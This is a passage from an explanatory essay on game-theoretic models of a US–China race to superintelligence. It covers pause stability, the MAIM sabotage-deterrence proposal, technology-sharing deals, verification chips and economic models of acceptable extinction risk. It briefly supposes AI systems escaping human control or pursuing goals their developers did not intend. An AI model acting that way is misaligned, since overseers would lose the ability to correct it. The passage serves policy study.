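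Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same estimate of c. If one puts c at 3 and the other at 1, the country with the lower estimate accelerates whatever its rival does, and the rival, knowing this, accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the two governments to agree on how great the danger is and find ways to verify each other's promises. They cite a 2025 paper by Young and point to nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which adversaries recognised a shared danger and restrained themselves. The convention is an awkward precedent, since the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

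### When nobody builds the technology

Many supporters of a pause want nobody to build superintelligence for now, an outcome this model leaves out but a smaller one can represent. If both sides pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If either side builds superintelligence, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each side loses K. Otherwise, the winner gains 1 and the other side loses 1. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe.

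A side that races alone gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses K with probability p, so its expected payoff is (1 − p) − pK. Breaking a mutual pause is worthwhile only if this payoff is positive, which requires p to be less than 1/(1 + K). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it.

The switch comes at a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. A critic who says that a treaty could hold only if disaster were more likely than not is in effect assuming that K is 1 or less, meaning that the end of humanity is no worse than victory is good.

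The next table sets K at 9 and shows one probability on each side of the switch.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both pause | I race alone | Both race | I pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 0 | −0.50 | −1.35 | −2.20 | Stag hunt |

When the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, a lone racer's expected gain from winning is 0.95 and its expected loss from catastrophe is 0.45. At 15 per cent, the expected gain falls to 0.85 and the expected loss rises to 1.35.

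A government with a K of 99 would be tempted to cheat only if it were more than 99 per cent sure of controlling superintelligence. Such confidence is hard to justify on present evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. But nobody can measure K, and a leader who thinks mainly about the next few years may put it far below 99.

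As with Tan's numbers, the payoff for losing does not affect the switch, because a side does not lose to its rival in a mutual pause or when it races alone. But it does matter when the danger is small. If losing carried no penalty, both sides would prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause whenever the chance of catastrophe was below about 5 per cent, and the game would be a deadlock.

The model's weak point is that it assigns the same probability of catastrophe to a lone racer, who has more time for safety work, as to two rivals in a close race. Suppose the danger is 15 per cent in a close race but only 5 per cent for a lone racer. Racing alone is then worth 0.50 and a mutual race −1.35, so each side would be tempted to break a pause even though both dread a mutual race. But a side that cheated might have to hurry before its rival found out, which would raise the danger again. Either way, anyone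 arguing that a pause would be stable has to show that racing stays dangerous after the rival has stopped, not just that a mutual race would be reckless.

### Dangers that a lone racer would still face

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe three such dangers, although they present them as reasons not to race at all. They are responding to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They then argue that, under these assumptions, the dangers of racing outweigh the benefits of winning.

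One danger is war, because a country would see a rival's system that could disable its nuclear deterrent as a mortal threat. It would have reason to attack the rival's data centres before the work was finished, and it might hope to keep a cyberattack or limited strike from escalating. Good security does not remove this danger, because a country that cannot keep up by stealing the leader's work may see an attack as its only option. A government that had stopped its own programme and then discovered a secret one abroad might be even more likely to attack than one still racing, because it would have no hope of winning.

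Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the risk of war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. They think a government might still risk an attack if it could see a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves, and they compare this with the risks the United States ran in the Cuban missile crisis.

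Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of superintelligence is more likely if the technology gives a decisive advantage, though they do not estimate the probability. Gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump. Methods of control that worked before the jump might fail after it, and developers would have little time to find new ones. A state racing alone could prepare for longer, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

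The remaining danger is a coup at home. A company, a project leader or part of the security services might control the system, and whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably overpower their own country too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. That gives citizens and most officials a strong reason to oppose the project, but it matters much less to the few people who expect to end up in charge, and an autocrat might even see more power at home as an advantage. Katzke and Futerman leave out this conflict of interest because they treat each state as a single player that wants to survive.

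Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table gives these payoffs only if the second player's number comes first in each cell. Under the usual convention, it would describe a harmony game.) The payoffs are not based on any estimate of the dangers. Katzke and Futerman claim that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer that neither builds superintelligence. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is hardly negligible, but in the small model above, with a K of 9, each side would still gain by cheating. Their conclusion needs either a larger probability or a disaster that leaders regard as much worse than losing nine victories.

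### "Better dead than Red"

Perhaps leaders do not see losing control of AI as much worse than falling behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

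Katzke and Futerman accept this ranking and still argue for cooperation. They assume that a state considers being at an adversary's mercy no better than human extinction. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers every result of that just as bad. The United States therefore builds the system, knowing that this could end humanity, because it thinks holding back is twice as likely to lead to the worst case.

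The same arithmetic implies that the United States would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent. This example assumes that the United States acts only out of fear, and a government that also wanted the benefits of having superintelligence would need the chance to be even lower.

The result is similar in the small model if K stays at 9 and the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent, but losing is now as bad as extinction, with a payoff of −9. A mutual pause is still worth 0 and racing alone −0.50, while a mutual race falls to −4.75 and pausing alone to −9. The game is still a stag hunt, so neither side would break a pause that it trusted the other to keep. However, a side that pauses while its rival races now does 4.25 worse than if it had raced too, compared with 0.85 before. Leaders who fear defeat this much would need far more assurance before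 they stopped.

A leader can also rank defeat and extinction equally by caring too little about extinction. If both are only as bad as victory is good, K is 1 and cheating is the better choice unless the chance of catastrophe is above 50 per cent. The slogan is compatible with either attitude. How the two disasters compare with the gain from winning matters more for the stability of a pause than how they compare with each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not include the comparison between extinction and defeat in their payoffs, but they note that if extinction is much worse, the case against racing is stronger than it is under their numbers.

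The case for restraint is harder to make to a leader who expects to lose during the pause, perhaps because the rival has a faster-growing economy or a larger army and AI looks like the only way to keep up. Suppose such a leader values a mutual pause at −0.6 instead of 0. With a K of 9 and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth −0.50, which is now better than pausing. Cheating stops being worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe reaches 16 per cent, up from 10. Fear of defeat can therefore undermine a pause, but only if the fear persists during the pause.

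### How much winning would be worth

Showing that the prize is smaller than it looks also makes cheating less attractive. If winning were worth 0.5 instead of 1 and K stayed at 9, a mutual pause would become stable at a danger of about 5 per cent instead of 10.

Supporters of racing usually assume that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would provide one. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29.

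A long lead may be hard to build. Pushing the frontier forward may become more expensive with each step, while followers can train their own systems on the leader's outputs. Rivals could also steal the leader's systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level means being able to resist the most capable state attackers. Even a country with far better AI would have to manufacture drones and other weapons in large numbers, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

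One objection is that AI systems might start improving themselves so quickly that a small lead became a huge one before anyone could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such an "intelligence explosion" would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would have the advantage. This answer is only partial, because an intelligence explosion could raise both the chance of total victory and the chance of disaster, and a government would still have to weigh the two.

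This argument is also in some tension with the one in *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence would not give its owner a decisive advantage, other states have less reason to go to war to stop it, and a coup is less likely to succeed. If it would, the prize is as large as supporters of racing say. The two arguments are more convincing as alternatives than together, because one assumes superintelligence is powerful enough to be terrifying and the other assumes it is not powerful enough to be worth a large risk.

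This leaves out a middle case, in which AI gives a country a lasting economic and military lead without threatening anyone's survival. The lead would be worth having and the danger might be small, so the game could easily be a prisoner's dilemma, or even deadlock. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and countries will use it everywhere. They propose to restrict only projects that aim at superintelligence, and they think the United States could keep seeking a general lead in technology. But a country pursuing a general lead may get close to superintelligence anyway, and its rival may not be able to tell how close.

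### What each side believes about its rival

In a stag hunt, a mistaken belief that the rival is racing can start a race that neither side wanted.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers let anyone download many of their best models. They worried that if the United States raced because it expected China to, China could start racing in response.

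Rendall and colleagues still doubted in October 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and write that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. American policy has been inconsistent. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on AI chips and now lets Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

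This is useful evidence against the claim that both governments have already committed to winning at any cost, but weaker evidence that they would agree to stop. Public statements are a poor guide to secret programmes, and companies can race without their governments. A government that has not joined a race to superintelligence may still refuse to halt work its companies do for commercial reasons.

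Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, since a country can influence its rival through cooperation or deterrence. However, racing is the better choice in that case under their own payoffs.

Each side therefore needs convincing evidence that the other has stopped. Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough, because a state in a stag hunt breaks an agreement only if it thinks its rival is likely to break it. Their main worry comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets.

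Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence. With current methods, a project would need enormous data centres that other countries could easily observe. A state could keep its largest training centres apart from the computers that run its military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training centres without learning about the military systems. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could provide further checks. But a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions, so observers may learn how much computing power a country has but not how it is used. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

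They think such a treaty would probably need little enforcement, because each state would have its own reasons to comply and the threat of war might deter any that did not. This follows only if both governments are in a stag hunt.

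## The case that restraint must be enforced or paid for

If governments are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, a pause needs a penalty for breaking it or a reward for keeping it. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual pause, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for pausing alone. A penalty of 1.5 for breaking a mutual pause cuts the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 1.5, so each government would rather keep the pause. A reward of 1.5 for keeping the pause also works, because it raises the payoff from 2 to 3.5.

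Either method produces a stag hunt, in which a mutual race is still stable. To make it unstable, the penalty would have to apply even when both countries race. A mutual race would then be worth −0.5 to a country, which would do better to pause alone. An outside authority could impose such a penalty, but two rivals would struggle to impose it on each other, because each would be punishing the other for racing while racing itself.

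### From sabotage to cooperation

Root starts with a single-round game in which the United States and China can each cooperate or sabotage the other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both choose sabotage. Later versions add repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough. Root finds that each addition makes the competition worse.

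This effect of repetition is surprising because repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting a victim retaliate in the next round. But the chance to retaliate is worth little if one side might win outright or destroy the other's ability to respond.

The final version adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Root concludes that these shared dangers could give the two countries reason to cooperate on non-proliferation.

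Some invented payoffs illustrate how the ranking of outcomes might change as AI advances. Each country gains 10 from an undisturbed AI programme and 7 from a sabotaged one. Sabotage also shifts the balance of power, which at first adds 1 to the saboteur's payoff and subtracts 1 from the victim's. Once decisive weapons are possible, the shift is worth 5. If both countries sabotage, the two shifts cancel out. In the last row, any sabotage also creates a shared danger that lowers each country's payoff by 6, because governments that attack each other's laboratories cannot work together to keep dangerous systems out of other hands.

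| Version | Neither sabotages | I sabotage alone | Both sabotage | Only my rival sabotages | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and a small advantage | 10 | 11 | 7 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Decisive weapons | 10 | 15 | 7 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Decisive weapons and shared danger | 10 | 9 | 1 | −4 | Stag hunt |

Decisive weapons raise the gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival from 1 to 5, so preventing sabotage would take a much larger penalty. The shared danger turns that gain into a loss of 1, but mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium.

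The last row depends on the assumption that sabotage makes the world more dangerous. But sabotage also slows AI development, and a large enough slowdown might reduce the shared danger. One well-known proposal relies on this effect.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence would have to expect them to sabotage its project first. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine of nuclear retaliation, but in MAIM the attack comes before the harm, to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat can therefore work even if the victim never finds out who attacked it.

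They think leading AI projects are easy targets. The data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to physical strikes. This "escalation ladder" gives the other side several chances to back down.

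The threat of sabotage could change both of a country's reasons for racing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a country that pauses while its rival races gets 0. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, and success puts both countries back in a mutual pause, that country gets 1.8 on average. This is more than the 1 it would get from an ordinary mutual race, so it no longer has to race out of fear.

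The temptation to win is harder to remove. A country that races alone still has a 10 per cent chance of getting 3, and otherwise gets the 2 it would have had by pausing. On average it gets 2.1, so racing is worthwhile unless the project costs more than 0.1. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the same objection in words in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops or its rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try.

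Rivals could also punish a country whose attempt fails. If the project costs 0.1 and the punishment adds a loss of 0.4, sabotage has to work only about 64 per cent of the time to deter the attempt. But rivals would have to threaten things other than the AI project, which makes a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Rivals could reserve their most severe threats for the riskiest methods and so push the state towards safer ones. The state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. These effects would slow the race and perhaps make it safer, which is useful but far short of a pause. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state would make an all-out bid if it expected such a response.

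### What rivals would have to see and be able to do

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to explain the line clearly and see when someone crosses it. The rivals must also have the ability and the will to respond. Finally, the threatened loss must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and its leaders must take both into account.

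Hendrycks and colleagues draw their main red line at "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Abecassis thinks this is too late because such systems might improve too quickly for anyone to respond, and companies are already automating research in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools.

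Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive the attack would have to be. But this comparison leaves out the difficulty of detection. A country would notice at once if a cyberattack shut down its power grid, but might not notice that a foreign laboratory had stopped using human researchers.

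Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because the sabotage is supposed to punish behaviour that nobody can see without inspections. A government could avoid this problem by threatening something else, but he expects states to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later, which is more plausible but works only while laboratories are easy to spy on. They advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Yet weak security could help the terrorists and criminals whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep away from dangerous AI.

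Even a government with full knowledge of a rival's project might not be able to stop it. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts a model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. He has also seen the two countries sabotage each other repeatedly in role-playing exercises about a race to superintelligence, which slowed both but stopped neither. He admits that this is a small sample, and exercises reflect their designers' assumptions. But delay alone would not satisfy a government that expected to lose everything when its rival finished.

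Rivals may also face a deadline for attacking. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says rapid AI progress could let a state with a large enough lead interfere with its adversaries' AI development. Rivals might therefore have to attack before they were sure they needed to. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get so far ahead, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. If they are right, the deadline is less pressing.

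A government that attacks early might misread harmless work and start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this risk but blame the race itself, which they say would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM. They think discussing red lines and agreeing on inspections would make mistakes less likely. That may be true, but states could do both without a doctrine that makes attacking a rival's data centres look legitimate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes such an alternative, based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

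Abecassis would keep deterrence but set the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to see than research methods, and a rival would have more time to act. But states would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Instead of threatening its rival, a country that is ahead could pay it to stop. In their draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider payment in technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they are not building weapons.

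In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Research can produce a discovery, and it can also cause an accident that harms both states. One discovery will eventually turn out to be "transformative AI", but nobody knows in advance which one. The state that makes that discovery gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

Under the proposed deal, the trailing state stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the trailing state an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

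In the main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Under the deal, the leader shares every new discovery, so it gains 0.45 from each one in later periods instead of 0.9. In return, it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and each state's expected loss from accidents falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per period because only one state does research.

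The deal works in this example only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking that it prefers to race. With a gap of three or more, the leader is confident enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect does not always occur. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, for instance, a state that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything.

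A larger difference between winning and losing can make the deal easier to reach, because fear of losing persuades the leader to share. In the main example, the laggard loses 4 per period if it loses the race, and winning is worth 1. If the loss is only 1, the laggard accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader never does. In most models of an AI race, a larger difference makes restraint harder.

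Stafford and Trager explain why money may work less well than shared technology. If the leader pays cash and shares nothing, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer compete and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this, so it starts racing before that point. The leader, expecting that in turn, stops paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal may never begin. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader always has a reason to keep its side of the deal.

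Sharing technology might also make a deal backfire. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The 1968 treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager credit that promise with persuading many countries to join, and note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons although about 40 could build them. But we can't tell how much of this restraint came from sharing technology, because some of those countries were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally.

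A laggard might also cheat by doing research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that this sometimes ruins the deal. But if research is expensive enough, accidents are likely or damaging, or transformative AI is far away, the laggard does better by keeping to the deal, even when the leader cannot check.

Only one side stops under this arrangement, which is the main problem for anyone who wants a mutual pause. The leader continues towards transformative AI, which in the model cannot itself cause a catastrophe. The arrangement could reduce accidents along the way and relieve some of the pressure to hurry, but it would not protect either state if the leader lost control of what it built. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a complete ban might be better for the most dangerous technologies.

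### Chips that check or enforce an agreement

Both threats and rewards work better if each side can tell what the other is doing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", suggest building a small security processor into AI chips. The processor could prove to outsiders how someone had used the chip, or block work that an agreement prohibited.

Their model asks when a state would secretly break such an agreement, knowing that the other side will start racing once it finds out. Keeping the agreement is worth 1. Winning the race is worth U, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and w is the cheat's chance of winning if it does not, the agreement holds when

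U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie set U at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent. Cheating is then worth 1.35 × w, so the agreement holds if w, the cheat's chance of winning, is below 1 divided by 1.35, or 0.74. At a 70 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth about 0.95 and the state keeps the agreement, but at 80 per cent it is worth 1.08 and the state cheats. If the other side discovered the cheating immediately, w would be close to 0.5, well below the limit.

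Aarne and Petrie base their figure for catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. They double this because their figure is for the risk if states do not cooperate, and it also covers disasters such as a war between great powers. Setting p at 5 per cent instead would lower the limit only from 0.74 to 0.70.

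The value of winning matters much more. The next table keeps p at 10 per cent.

| Value of winning (agreement = 1) | The agreement holds if the cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.22 |

If U is above about 2.2, the agreement fails even if the other side detects cheating immediately, because an even chance of winning is enough to justify cheating. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a compromise between states that are content with what they have and states that value every extra piece of territory or wealth equally. They put U between 2 and 10 for the second kind of state. The figure of 0.74 therefore depends on an assumption about governments' preferences, which better chips cannot change.

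Aarne and Petrie also state that cooperation is stable if p is greater than 1/U, whatever the cheat's chance of winning, but their condition gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U. If winning is worth 4, the correct threshold is a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, not the 25 per cent given by the printed rule. At 30 per cent, a state that was sure to win any race that avoided catastrophe would still expect a payoff of 2.8 from cheating.

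They concede that it is unrealistic to treat losing as no better than catastrophe, and that correcting this could make cheating more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

Chips that block prohibited work make cheating harder than chips that only report how they are used, but they could also make an agreement less stable. A state that found a way around the restrictions could pull far ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. With reporting alone, each side can respond quickly to cheating, which keeps the cheat's advantage small. But if the agreement collapses, both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips, and a very fast race could follow.

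Both sides would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could examine random chips from the factory in detail. Testing one in every thousand would give them about a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips. The agreement would also have to cover powerful chips made without the processor, since a state could otherwise use a secret stock of them.

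A state that is already ahead may need an extra incentive to join an agreement. If winning is worth 1.5 (U) and p is 10 per cent, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.08 from the race but only 1 from an equal agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. These would have to be worth more than 0.08 to the leader, or more than 0.44 if winning were worth 2.

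## How risk aversion changes the choice

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the value of winning depends on how much a government wants more wealth or power when it already has plenty. If each gain matters less than the one before, the government is risk-averse, because it would gain little from winning and lose a lot in a catastrophe. In the best-known model of AI and extinction, a less risk-averse decision-maker would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction, while a more risk-averse one would refuse a one-in-twenty chance.

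### One decision-maker and no rival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster economic growth. A single decision-maker chooses for everyone, and there is no rival. Jones, an economist at Stanford, measures a person's welfare, or utility, with a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is the person's consumption and death has a utility of 0. The coefficient γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant ū makes life better than death. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c.

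With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so utility can rise without limit. When γ is 2, utility is ū − 1/c. Starting from a consumption of 1, the first doubling adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.25, and utility stays below ū however much consumption grows.

Jones sets ū using the value Americans place on their own safety. A year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption. If today's consumption is 1, today's utility is then 6 for any γ. When γ is 2, ū is 7, so infinite wealth would raise utility only from 6 to 7.

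In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for each year it runs and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. The decision-maker chooses how long to run it. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as 1 per cent of the value of a year of life is less than 10 per cent of a year's consumption. So the decision-maker should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

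With log utility, a year of life is worth 6 + log c times annual consumption. This multiple reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 per cent risk of extinction. When γ is 2, the multiple is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 per cent. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent risk. When γ is 3, the risk by the time the multiple reaches 10 is 2 per cent.

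If the annual risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, the decision-maker would stop when a year of life was worth five times annual consumption. It is already worth six times, so the decision-maker would never run the AI, even with log utility. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Since the decision-maker would run the AI for 40 years at 1 per cent risk but never at 2 per cent, the result is a poor guide to policy until someone can measure the risk.

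The economy in this model grows only while the AI is running, which overstates the benefit of AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, lets the economy grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. With nearly log utility and a 1 per cent annual risk, this change cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. When γ is 2, the decision-maker never switches the AI on.

### The largest acceptable risk

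Jones's second model includes ordinary growth and turns the choice into a single gamble. The decision-maker either adopts AI for good or never does. Adopting it brings an immediate chance δ of extinction, and faster growth if humanity survives. Adoption is worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × (value of the future with AI) > value of the future without it,

so the largest acceptable risk is 1 minus the second value divided by the first.

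Jones discounts the future at 2 per cent a year, half of which reflects ordinary mortality. When γ is 2, a life at maximum utility would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. From this he subtracts the shortfall due to limited consumption, which shrinks as people get richer. With ordinary growth of 2 per cent, the shortfall is 1/0.04, or 25, which leaves 325. With AI-driven growth of 10 per cent, it is 1/0.12, or 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

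The table gives Jones's results for different values of γ. In the "infinite growth" columns, AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite growth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
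| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10 per cent growth, but halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk about sixfold. Jones counts extra years of life at full value, while extra consumption is worth less as people grow richer. Saving people from disease and risking their extinction both change their chance of being alive, so one can directly offset the other. A cautious decision-maker might therefore refuse AI expected to bring only wealth, but accept equally dangerous AI expected to cure cancer and heart disease.

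### How high the ceiling is and whose welfare counts

The acceptable risk depends on how close people's utility already is to its upper limit. Jones attributes the low figures to bounded utility, meaning utility that has such a limit. But utility is also bounded when γ is 1.01, and the acceptable risk for infinite wealth is still 93 per cent. The limit in that case is 106, compared with utility of 6 today, so people still have much to gain. By Jones's formula, a γ of 1.5 lowers the limit to 8 and gives an acceptable risk of 10 per cent for fast growth, about twice the figure for a γ of 2.

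Nobody has observed how people value a fiftyfold rise in income, so any estimate of γ must be extrapolated far beyond the choices it was based on. Advanced AI might also offer kinds of experience that money cannot buy today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a future in which life is twice as good as it is now. In Jones's model, life cannot become twice as good when γ is 2, because utility is 6 today and can never rise above 7.

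Bostrom counts only the welfare of people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could reduce death rates at every age to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

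Bostrom then allows for risk aversion over years of life. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, even though the average outcome is no worse than what they have. He uses a γ of 0.26, taken from health research. In the simple choice above, without discounting, this lowers the limit only from 97 to about 93 per cent. In his fuller model, where launching later is safer, it lengthens the best delay and somewhat reduces the risk at launch. His 0.26 measures attitudes to extra years of life, while Jones's 2 measures attitudes to extra consumption, so they are not two estimates of the same quantity.

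The mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to this approach in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He argues that Bostrom leaves out future generations and what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though this is only a guess. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that objection holds even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right.

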